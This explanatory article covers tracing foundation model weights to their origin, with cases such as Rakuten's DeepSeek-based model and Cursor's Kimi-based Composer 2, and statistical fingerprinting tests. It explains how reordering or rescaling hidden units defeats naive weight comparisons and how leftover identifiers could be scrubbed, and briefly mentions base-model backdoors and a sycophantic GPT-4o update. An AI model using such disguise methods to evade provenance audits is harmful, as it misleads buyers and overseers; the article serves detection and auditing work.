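# Tracing the origin of foundation model weights and monitoring their use in critical deployments

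## What does it mean to trace a model's weights to their origin?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt for many uses. Most chatbots, coding assistants and programs that summarise medical notes run on one. The firm selling such a product often did not train the underlying model. It may have taken another firm's model, trained it further and renamed it, so that the buyer, the user and sometimes even the seller do not know which model it started as. Tracing a model to its origin means finding out which earlier model its weights came from and how they were changed. Monitoring means keeping track of which model a service actually runs, especially where a mistake could hurt someone, and noticing when that model changes.

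### Weights, and how one model becomes another

A language model turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers, and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions fit the training data. Almost everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, which are kept in ordinary files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, about what a cheap memory stick holds.

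A model's architecture is a poorer guide to its origin than its weights, because Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build their models from much the same parts. Cisco, which publishes a free tool for comparing models, points out that a configuration file describes the architecture but cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them from scratch.

Training a model from scratch is very expensive, so most developers start from an existing one, called the base model. Any model they make by changing its weights is a derivative. The most common way to make one is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new and usually narrower data. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) write this as θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where training the old weights θ on dataset D with settings c produces the new weights θ′. The new model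 starts with everything in the old one, and its training doesn't change the old model.

Pruning deletes weights, or whole layers, that contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but introduces some rounding error. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. A merged model therefore has several parents, and the family tree becomes a network. Distillation trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The teacher shapes the student, but the student's file need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

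Real models go through several of these steps in a row. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) maps the relations between models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Alibaba fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Another user uploaded a quantised copy of the fine-tuned version, and NVIDIA combined the fine-tuned version with a Google image model to make Eagle2.5-8B. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that the site held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and cites a measurement that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. Uploaders can name a base model in a field on the model's page, but this is optional and nobody checks what they enter.

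### Downloaded models and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the licence restricts their use. A hosted model's weights stay on the operator's computers, and customers send it text and get text back.

The operator of a hosted model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because no one can recall the copies. Open-weight models also tend to pass through more people and organizations, often in several countries.

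Downloadable and hosted models present roughly opposite problems for tracing. Someone who has downloaded a model can inspect its weights (white-box access), but the original publisher can no longer track it. The customer of a hosted model sees only its answers (black-box access), and the operator can replace the model without telling anyone. Knowing who hosts a model also doesn't establish its origin, because the host may be running a derivative of someone else's open-weight model. Some arrangements fall in between. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that fine-tune a provider's model on the provider's machines and then market the result to end users.

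### One hospital, four names

An invented example shows how knowledge of a model's origin gets lost. A laboratory called Halden releases an open-weight base model, Halden-8B. A firm called Corvane downloads it, fine-tunes it on discharge letters and publishes the result as Corvane Clinical. Another firm, Pellam, quantises Corvane's model to fit on a small server and names the compressed file Pellam Edge. Pellam then builds the file into a program that summarises patient records, which a hospital buys under the name WardNote.

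Halden knows how it trained the model and on what data, but it does not know that Corvane exists. Corvane knows its own discharge letters and that it started with Halden-8B, but it knows only what Halden published about the base model's training data. Corvane leaves the base-model field blank in its hurry to release, so Pellam knows that it compressed Corvane Clinical but may never have heard of Halden. The hospital has a contract with Pellam and a product called WardNote. If WardNote runs on the hospital's own server, the weights are stored there, though the contract may forbid inspecting them. If Pellam hosts it, the hospital has access only to the summaries.

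Omissions like Corvane's are common. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Nearly two-thirds of the publishers said that time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully. About one in ten said the same about wanting to keep the base model's details private, though people who hide a base model on purpose may be less likely to say so in a survey. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model further back than its immediate parent, as Pellam would need to do to find Halden. Most relied on tags, papers and reputation, while 24% of publishers and 14.7% of users checked a base model by manual audit or by inspecting the weights. These figures are rough because the samples were small and made up of volunteers, who probably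 care more about documentation than most.

Asking the seller does not always help buyers further down the chain. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined 39 forms in which vendors described their AI products to US public agencies. On training data, 22 of the 39 received the lowest possible score. Some vendors were protecting trade secrets, while others had built on a model such as GPT-4 and could not disclose what its developer had not told them. British hospitals are in a similar position because National Health Service purchasing frameworks require evidence of safety and effectiveness but, according to *When Innovation Leaves People Behind*, not full disclosure of datasets, training procedures or model design.

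### Six different questions about origin

"Where does WardNote come from?" has several correct answers. *Models don't have passports*, by Chang, Shah and colleagues, which Cisco and the model-testing company VAIL published in August 2026, separates six kinds of information about a model's supply chain. The table applies them to WardNote and adds the invented detail that Halden used another laboratory's chatbot to write some of its practice questions.

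| Kind of information | What it covers | In the WardNote case |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Halden, Corvane and Pellam; the hospital sees only Pellam |
| Weight provenance | The chain of base models, fine-tunes, formal distillation, merges and other changes to the weights | Halden-8B, then Corvane's fine-tuning, then Pellam's quantisation |
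| Data provenance | Where the data for training and evaluation came from, and how people changed it | Halden's broad training data and Corvane's discharge letters |
| Influence through other models' outputs | Models that wrote training text, labels, critiques or reward signals | The chatbot that wrote practice questions for Halden |
| Operational control | Who hosts the system, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | Pellam, if it hosts WardNote or sends updates |
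| Behaviour | Similarities that a tester can observe | WardNote may phrase things much as Halden-8B does |

These answers can differ for real products too. NVIDIA publishes AceReason-Nemotron-7B, so the first row of the table makes it an American firm's model. Its weights, however, descend from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a DeepSeek release on a Qwen base, and so from two Chinese companies. If a hospital in Manchester downloaded the model and ran it on its own server with no outside connection, the hospital would have operational control. Knowing the publisher's country is not enough for a buyer to judge either the risk of patient data leaving the building, which depends on operational control, or the risk of a flaw in the base model, which depends on where the weights came from.

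### Where provenance stops

Cisco uses the term "model provenance" only for weight provenance, the verifiable history of how a model got its trained weights. Its Model Provenance Constitution counts two models as linked if at least one of five conditions holds: one was trained starting from the other's trained weights; one learned from the other by distillation; one was produced from the other by a mechanical step such as quantisation, pruning or merging; the two are identical copies; or a chain of these links connects them. Cisco also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count as links. For example, Llama-2 and Open LLaMA share a design and a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), but different teams trained them from scratch, so neither descends from the other. The 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 are not linked either, despite sharing a family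 name.

The definition is deliberately narrow. If a shared design were enough, one licence could apply to every model built to that design, and audits would produce many false alarms. Cisco labels doubtful pairs independent because, it reasons, a false accusation does immediate harm, while later reviews and audits will catch a missed link. Cisco seems right about the harm, but it is optimistic to expect later checks to catch missed links, given how few people in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues had ever looked past a model's parent.

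The hardest case is learning from another model's outputs. Chang and colleagues count "formal distillation" as provenance, but not training on synthetic data (text that a model wrote) when that is the only connection between the two models. Formal distillation usually means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "fracture" 70% and "sprain" 20%, training adjusts the student's weights until it gives about the same probabilities. With synthetic data, the teacher generates finished text, which someone may filter and mix with human writing, and the student is trained on the teacher's words without their probabilities.

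In announcing the Constitution, Cisco makes a general case for a narrow definition but does not defend this particular line. It lists synthetic data among the open areas where it expects to revise the text. One possible argument for the line is that formal distillation ties a student to a teacher that someone deliberately chose, whereas text written by models now appears all over the web. If every trace of that text counted, nearly all recent models would be relatives, and the term would no longer be useful.

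However, formal distillation, like training on synthetic text, need not copy any weights. In both cases, the student is linked to the teacher because the teacher's outputs shaped the student's weights. Training a student on a million answers from a single teacher is therefore much closer to distillation than to training on web text. What counts as derivation is a choice, and other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere. Ogawa and colleagues count only fine-tuning, because a merged model has more than one parent and doesn't fit in a tree where each model has only one. Ajibode and colleagues use "provenance" for a model's entire origin and history.

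The boundary that a rule or contract adopts has practical consequences. NVIDIA documents that it has used Qwen models to generate training data. A Nemotron model built on NVIDIA's own base weights but trained partly on such data has no Qwen provenance under Cisco's definition. Cisco's scheme has a separate entry for Qwen's influence, so a buyer can ask about it, but a contract that requires only "provenance" would not cover it.

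Whether WardNote descends from Halden-8B is a fact about the past. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that helps to recognise the model and its derivatives. It is evidence of descent, but it can be weak or misleading. Cisco accepts a claim of descent only if it is backed by official documentation that names the parent and the method, a direct check of the weight files, or an authoritative outside analysis.

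### Why anyone traces, and what makes a deployment critical

The most common reason to trace a model's weights is to enforce a licence. Halden's terms may bind Corvane's model and Pellam's after it, and some licences set conditions by the size of the company using the model. To enforce these terms, the owner has to show which model came first, because similarity alone doesn't reveal which was derived from the other. Another reason is that a weakness in a base model can survive in its derivatives.

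Tracing also speeds up incident response. Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in Halden-8B, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The hospital needs to know within hours whether WardNote is affected, but an inventory organized by publisher lists WardNote only under Pellam. Ajibode and colleagues found that people in this position mostly run tests on their own model and hope to see the fault. Such tests are likely to miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The last reason for tracing is that some governments and buyers restrict models by origin, and nobody can apply such a rule to a model whose origin they do not know.

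All of this matters more in a critical deployment, where a model's failure or manipulation could seriously harm people or essential services, as in defence, energy, health or finance. "Critical" describes the use rather than the model, so deploying Halden-8B is critical when it summarises a patient's drug allergies but not when it writes canteen menus. How critical the use is also depends on whether a doctor checks the summary against the record, whether the program can place orders by itself, and whether the ward can carry on when the program fails.

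European law on medical AI works similarly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a foundation model with no specific medical purpose generally falls under the rules for general-purpose models. The firm that gives it a medical purpose, or sells a system built on it under its own name, takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. In the invented chain, that firm is Pellam, two steps away from the people who trained the model. If Pellam never receives Halden's documents, it may have no contract that lets it demand them.

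## How have undisclosed base models come to light in real products?

In March 2026, outside developers traced new models from Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, and Cursor, an American maker of coding software, to Chinese models that neither company had named at launch. In both cases, the clue was a name that someone had left in place.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March. In its press release, Rakuten called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said it had developed the model under GENIAC, a Japanese government programme that supports makers of generative AI. On its website, Rakuten describes building the models in this series internally. Rakuten (2026) also published the weights on Hugging Face, with a model card (the page that describes a model to its users). In the card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" and its own bilingual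 data, engineering and research, but does not name a base model.

Models on Hugging Face usually come with a small file called config.json, which specifies the model's architecture and the size of each part. According to *Japan's 'Self-Developed' 700B AI Model*, from Black & White Path, developers opened Rakuten's file within hours of the launch and found the entry "deepseek_v3". Coinlive adds that the model's size and context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) matched those of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither outlet carries much authority, but the match in size is easy to check. Rakuten's own model card lists 671 billion weights, of which the model uses 37 billion for each fragment of text, and DeepSeek-V3 has the same numbers.

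Rakuten is unlikely to have trained DeepSeek's design from scratch, because a team doing so would have little reason to keep every size the same, and Rakuten itself credits the open-source community with part of the work. The configuration file cannot rule this out, since it does not show whether anyone copied the weights. Comparing the two sets of weights would settle the question, as it has in other disputes, and anyone can do so because both sets are public.

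Rakuten's model card still does not mention DeepSeek. The omission matters more than usual because GENIAC exists to build up Japan's own AI development, and Coinlive reports that the programme gave Rakuten some computing power. Adapting a strong foreign model to Japanese may be a sensible use of public money, but it is a different project from training a new model.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2, which Cursor also launched in March, runs on the company's servers, so outsiders could not open its configuration file. A developer who posts on X as Fynn found a clue in the data that Cursor's servers sent to users' programs. The data contained an internal identifier that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's launch post had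 not mentioned Kimi.

Cursor disclosed the base model of Composer 2 in stages. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* recounts that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, first wrote, "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" The company then confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged the omission and said that Cursor would be clearer about provenance in future announcements.

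eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Robinson also said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing for its own training as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5. The figure is Cursor's own, and it does not affect whether Composer 2 descends from Kimi. Under Cisco's definition, Composer 2 is a descendant because Cursor started from Moonshot's trained weights, however long the later training lasted.

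Cursor's product also raised a licence question, because Moonshot's public licence requires some large commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in their product, and Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". Moonshot did not complain. It stated that Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. A private agreement of that kind can set different terms from the public licence, so Cursor may not have broken any rule. Its customers still did not know which model they were using, even though the model's owner had permitted the use. A buyer who asks only whether a model is properly licensed can get a truthful yes without learning where it came from.

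*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, as another derivative of Kimi K2.5.

### Companies that named the base themselves

Other companies have built on Chinese models and said so from the start. Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to large law firms, announced on 20 August 2026 that it had built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026), says Harvey had until then mainly used closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Harvey said that training took about 150 Nvidia B300 chips and two months, and that Tenet beat both Kimi K3 and leading American models on complex legal tasks. These are a seller's claims about its own product, but they suggest one reason to be open, since Harvey could not have advertised an improvement over the base model without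 naming it.

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, disclosed more when it announced humain-m3, an Arabic-language model. HUMAIN (2026) stated that it had commissioned the model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which built it on its own MiniMax-M3 and trained it further on more than a trillion fragments of Arabic text. Humain planned to release the weights under MiniMax's licence. Another Chinese report, 硅星人Pro's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*, cites Humain's figures, in which humain-m3 averaged 89.37% across seven Arabic tests, 9.03 points above MiniMax-M3. The unmodified Chinese model therefore already scored about 80%, which gives some idea of how much a base model contributes.

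A company that discloses the origin of one model does not necessarily do so for the next. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, later promised that a model with three trillion weights would be available in Saudi Arabia in December, and called the company "completely independent, resilient and sovereign". In Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, he credits Saudis with building the software and running the infrastructure. He says only that Humain is "bringing" the model, and does not name it or its developer.

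AI Singapore, the national programme behind the Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages, built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 on Alibaba's Qwen and included the base model's name in the product's name. This kind of disclosure takes little effort and is fairly durable, since it remains unless someone who later adapts the model removes "Qwen" from the name.

Airbnb disclosed its use of Qwen less formally, in an October 2025 interview in which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on the model. Airbnb uses Qwen through hosting providers in the United States, so the weights are Chinese in origin but guests' messages are processed on American-operated machines. Guests can't learn either fact from the chat window.

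### How much reuse is there?

Hugging Face's report of 14 August 2026 gives the best public count of derivatives, though only for models on its own site. In the passage quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. Its next report, of 30 November, put the Qwen figure above 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), which is consistent with that daily rate.

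Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Some of the gap may come from what each side counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face found about 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base but more than 200,000 repositories tagged with its name, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*.

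Even the lower figure is not a count of distinct products. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published only 54 of them, and most of the rest are presumably the same few models repackaged many times. But counts based on what uploaders declare miss any model whose publisher leaves the base-model field blank, and counts of public repositories cannot include models like Composer 2, which stays on its owner's servers.

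Chinese developers once reused American models more than the reverse. Many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's Llama, as Stanford HAI notes in a brief on China's open-weight models. By September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base, according to Stanford figures reported by The Decoder. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), cites the August study's finding that most American open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. These adaptations include quantised copies, format conversions and versions tuned for particular chips, so the finding is less dramatic than it sounds. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many conversions but no original model of that size.

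Accounts of the same study also differ on what counts as building on a Chinese model. Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* says that "some" large American releases, rather than most, build on Chinese models or use material from Chinese laboratories. It gives Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, as an example. Tencent's report lists Inkling among the original American models. Both can be right if Thinking Machines trained its own weights but used something else from Chinese laboratories, such as training data.

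### Why downloads do not measure deployments

Download figures are larger and get more attention. Fortune (2026) reports that Qwen models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. But Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, not people or products, as Diario TI explains from the site's documentation. A company's automated tests may fetch the same model after every code change, and each fetch can add to the total.

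Repeated downloads by software can greatly inflate a model's download count. The AI Wire reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search engines compare pieces of text. That is about seven million a day, and most of them must come from software fetching a file that its owner has fetched before. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads. Those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, though Cursor, Harvey and Humain all built on models of that size.

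Download counts can also understate use, because a host needs to download a model only once to serve it to thousands of customers. The model card for Rakuten AI 3.0 showed 81 downloads in a month, while Rakuten was offering the model across its own services through an internal platform.

Download statistics are not very stable. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in its spring report that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads in total. The August report put the share at 85.6%. An existing model's lifetime total cannot fall, and the site did not grow nearly fast enough to explain the jump, so the two reports must have counted differently.

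Surveys and traffic data come closer to measuring actual use. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports a Mozilla survey in which 79% of developers said they use open models. Only 51% of those developers get them into a live product, compared with 63% for closed models. By late 2025, open-weight models also handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. The OpenRouter figure measures use, but only by that service's customers, and it doesn't show what developers tell their own users about the model.

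### How many cases remain unseen?

Cursor could have prevented its exposure by changing one identifier on its own server. Rakuten would have had slightly more to do, because loading software uses the "deepseek_v3" entry to choose the right program code. Rakuten would have had to supply a renamed copy of that code with the model. The layer sizes would have stayed readable, because the software needs them, but people are less likely to notice them than a competitor's name.

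Neither company seems to have had a strong reason to hide its base model. Moonshot had authorised Cursor's use, and DeepSeek publishes its weights for others to build on. A company that had broken a licence, or was selling to a government that bans Chinese models, would have much more to lose from being found out and would presumably check for leftover names of the base model before launch.

Both models also came from prominent companies whose products developers like to inspect. WardNote would not get that scrutiny, because nurses and doctors would see it only as a panel in a records system.

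The two exposures therefore show that such omissions happen, but not how often. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that he had seen many companies fine-tune open models on specialised data to make models for their own industries. He did not name the companies, and it is not publicly known how many of them tell their customers which model they started from.

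## What can the weight files themselves show?

Renaming a model removes clues like those that exposed Rakuten and Cursor, but it does not change the weights. Anyone who has the weight files of two models can compare them. The fastest checks take milliseconds but prove little, while the strongest can show that two models almost certainly share a starting point. All these checks require access to the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a hosted model like Composer 2.

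### Configuration files and tokenizers

A matching configuration file is a reason to look further, as it was with Rakuten. The next easiest check is to compare tokenizers. If two models cut text into the same fragments and number them in the same order, their tokenizers almost certainly came from the same place. But developers reuse tokenizers freely, so a match doesn't prove that one model's weights came from the other. Cisco gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which were trained independently but both use the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-NeoX.

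A different tokenizer or architecture does not rule out a shared origin either. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, gave a small Qwen model a different tokenizer and wiped its embeddings, the table that assigns a list of numbers to each text fragment. They then trained it on about 12 billion more fragments, and a comparison of weights still linked it to the original. The Korean company Upstage built SOLAR-10.7B from the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24. Its configuration file lists more layers than Mistral's, but all of them started as copies of Mistral's layers.

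### Why a direct comparison can fail

The obvious next step is to take the same weight matrix from both models, write each out as a long list of numbers, a and b, and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

A score of 1 means the lists are the same apart from overall scale. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative scores close to 1 against its base model. Matrices from separate training runs score close to 0 because their weights are positive about as often as negative, so the products cancel out.

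Suppose three weights in Halden-8B are (3, 1, −2) and the same three in Corvane Clinical are (2.9, 1.1, −2.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.999. If Corvane Clinical stores the same values in a different order, as (1.1, −2.1, 2.9), the similarity drops to −0.33.

Corvane can do this without changing any of the model's answers. Each layer of a model computes thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and adds up their contributions. The order of the units does not affect the sum, so Corvane can shuffle them if it reorders the weights leading into and out of them to match. In many layers, it can also multiply some of the weights leading into a unit by ten and divide the weights leading out by ten. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) identifies reordering as an important attack on fingerprints because it needs no retraining and very little computation.

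Better tests therefore use quantities that such changes do not affect. An early method, HuRef, multiplies certain weight matrices together before comparing them. A language model uses two matrices, Q and K, to calculate how much each earlier word matters to the current one, and they act only through their product QKᵀ. If Corvane replaces Q with QC and K with K(C⁻¹)ᵀ, both matrices look different, but C and C⁻¹ cancel in the product. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef also turns its result into a picture so that people can compare two models by eye. *SELF* (2025) uses the singular values of such products, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. Reordering rows and columns does not change these values.

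REEF, another early method, compares two models' internal values rather than their weights. It runs the same texts through both models and checks whether texts that produce similar values in one also do so in the other. *REEF* (2024) reports that the similarity score stayed at 1 when the researchers reordered or rescaled the weights of three models, while several other measures fell almost to 0 after reordering.

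A similarity measure that is unaffected by attempts to disguise a model can also miss real differences between models. *FNF* (2026) found that the measure behind REEF gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships. When the threshold was set so that each method wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related, REEF identified 63% of related pairs and HuRef 94%.

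### A test with a known error rate

A similarity of 0.8 means little without knowing what unrelated models would score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to work out that baseline for any particular pair with little computation.

Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test is designed to reject, is that the two models are independent (θ₁ ⊥ θ₂). In practice, this means each began from its own random weights. The definition ignores training data, so two models trained on the same text count as independent. So does a student distilled from a teacher, provided the student had its own random start. The test therefore covers less than Cisco's definition of provenance, which includes distillation.

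The ideal test would retrain model 1 many times from new random starts and measure how much each result resembled model 2. That would cost millions, so Zhu and colleagues instead shuffle the hidden units of the finished model. The units are interchangeable at the start of training, and the usual training methods treat them all alike, so shuffling them before training would have produced the same model with its units shuffled. Each shuffled copy is therefore a model that training could just as easily have produced.

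If model 2 is independent, it has no reason to resemble the original more than the copies. If it is a derivative, its unit 17 still corresponds to unit 17 in the original, and shuffling breaks that match. The tester makes k copies, measures the similarity of each to model 2, and counts the number, r, that are at least as similar as the original. The p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (1 + k)

If none of 99 copies matches as well as the original, then k = 99 and r = 0, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four did, p would be 0.05. A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would give a result this extreme one time in a hundred, not that the chance of descent is 99%. Comparing a suspect with 150 unrelated models at this threshold should produce one or two matches by chance.

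Smaller p-values require more copies, which soon makes the test slow. A quicker version pairs each hidden unit in one model with its most similar partner in the other, using each unit once. It then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order, in which unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2, and so on. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so a standard formula gives the p-value without any copies. The test repeats this for each layer and combines the results by Fisher's method, which compares −2 Σ ln p with the value expected by chance.

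Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. For the related pairs, the test with 99 copies gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest it can give, and the quicker versions gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens starting from its base, Llama 2. The quick test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Llama 2.

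To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. The lowest of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

This guarantee doesn't help if Corvane shuffles its units after fine-tuning. The copies then match Halden-8B as well as Corvane's own model does, so the test finds nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Most modern layers feed each hidden unit through two matrices, and anyone who shuffles one has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model breaks. The test matches the units once through each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still recognised a derivative after the researchers replaced one of its 32 layers with a wider one trained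 from scratch to imitate it. They did this for each layer in turn, but never replaced all of them at once, as a determined copier might. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked as they should.

Zhang and Goldstein's test looks for the rotation that best aligns the embeddings of two models, then calculates how likely a fit that good would be by chance. It classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly. It also withstood added random noise. Noise as large as the weights cut a Llama model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 54% to 26%, about the level of guessing, but the alignment remained above 99% of its maximum. Zhang and Goldstein concede that some other combinations of changes might escape detection.

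Their p-values can be smaller than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Values that small rule out coincidence, but not every innocent explanation. Two models that start training from the same random weights also count as related in both studies, even if neither developer used the other's trained weights. This should be rare between companies, though two teams running the same public code with the same default settings could do it by accident.

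### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Most buyers will not write their own statistical tests. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit runs several ready-made comparisons on an ordinary processor. It first compares architecture and other metadata without loading any weights. If the result is unclear, it computes five signals from the weights and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. Cisco treats a score of 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin.

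The last column of this table follows from the arithmetic of each signal as Cisco describes it.

| Signal | What it compares | Effect of reordering units throughout the model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the embeddings of different text fragments lie relative to one another | None |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of the embeddings, which reflect how common each fragment is | None |
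| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the small normalisation layers | Lowers the score if the kit compares them position by position |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer | None |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of layers | Lowers the score |

The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score because of cases like StableLM and Pythia. Its first stage is harder to justify, because Cisco's claim that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related" contradicts its own warning about configuration files. The warning is correct, so a buyer with a serious question should run the weight comparison whatever the result of the first stage.

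In Cisco's own trial, the kit misclassified 4 of 111 pairs. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 narrower layers, or rebuilding the whole vocabulary. These appear to be related pairs that the kit missed, which would mean it raised no false alarms among the 56 unrelated pairs. That is a good result, but 56 pairs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

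A buyer who doesn't suspect a particular source can scan a model against Cisco's catalogue of fingerprints. The catalogue began with about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues used a version with 184 to compare NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Qwen, and they warn that the scores are neither probabilities nor proof of descent. A scan can only return models in the catalogue, so if Halden-8B is missing, a scan of WardNote will list the nearest models available, and the hospital might mistake a distantly similar model for WardNote's source.

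### Rebuilding a family tree

To enforce its licence, Halden would have to show which model came first, and none of these tests does that. Zhu and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, and Zhang and Goldstein say much the same of theirs.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2025) presents a method for recovering the whole tree from the weights. It first measures the distance between each pair of models, assuming that a child's weights stay closer to its parent's than to those of more distant relatives. It then infers which model in a pair is the parent from the number of extreme weights, which tends to rise during training on broad data and fall during fine-tuning. Finally, a standard algorithm picks the set of parent-to-child links that connects all the models and best fits these distances and directions.

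The number of extreme weights usually indicates which model is the parent, but not always. A developer who continues broad training on an existing model could push that number back up and make the child look like the parent. Merged models still do not fit in a tree, and missing models distort it. If Corvane Clinical had never appeared in public, Pellam Edge would look like a child of Halden-8B.

Scale is the larger obstacle. The 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face form about 4.2 trillion pairs. At a thousand comparisons a second, checking them all would take more than 130 years, and each comparison of full weights requires reading gigabytes of data. Sorting models by architecture first removes most of the pairs, and small stored fingerprints like Cisco's make the rest faster to compare. But sorting by architecture separates a model like SOLAR-10.7B from the Mistral model it came from,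 and a compact fingerprint lacks some of the detail needed to tell a parent from a sibling.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and uses only some of them for each text fragment. A developer can make such a model from an ordinary one by copying its blocks several times and training further, a method called upcycling.

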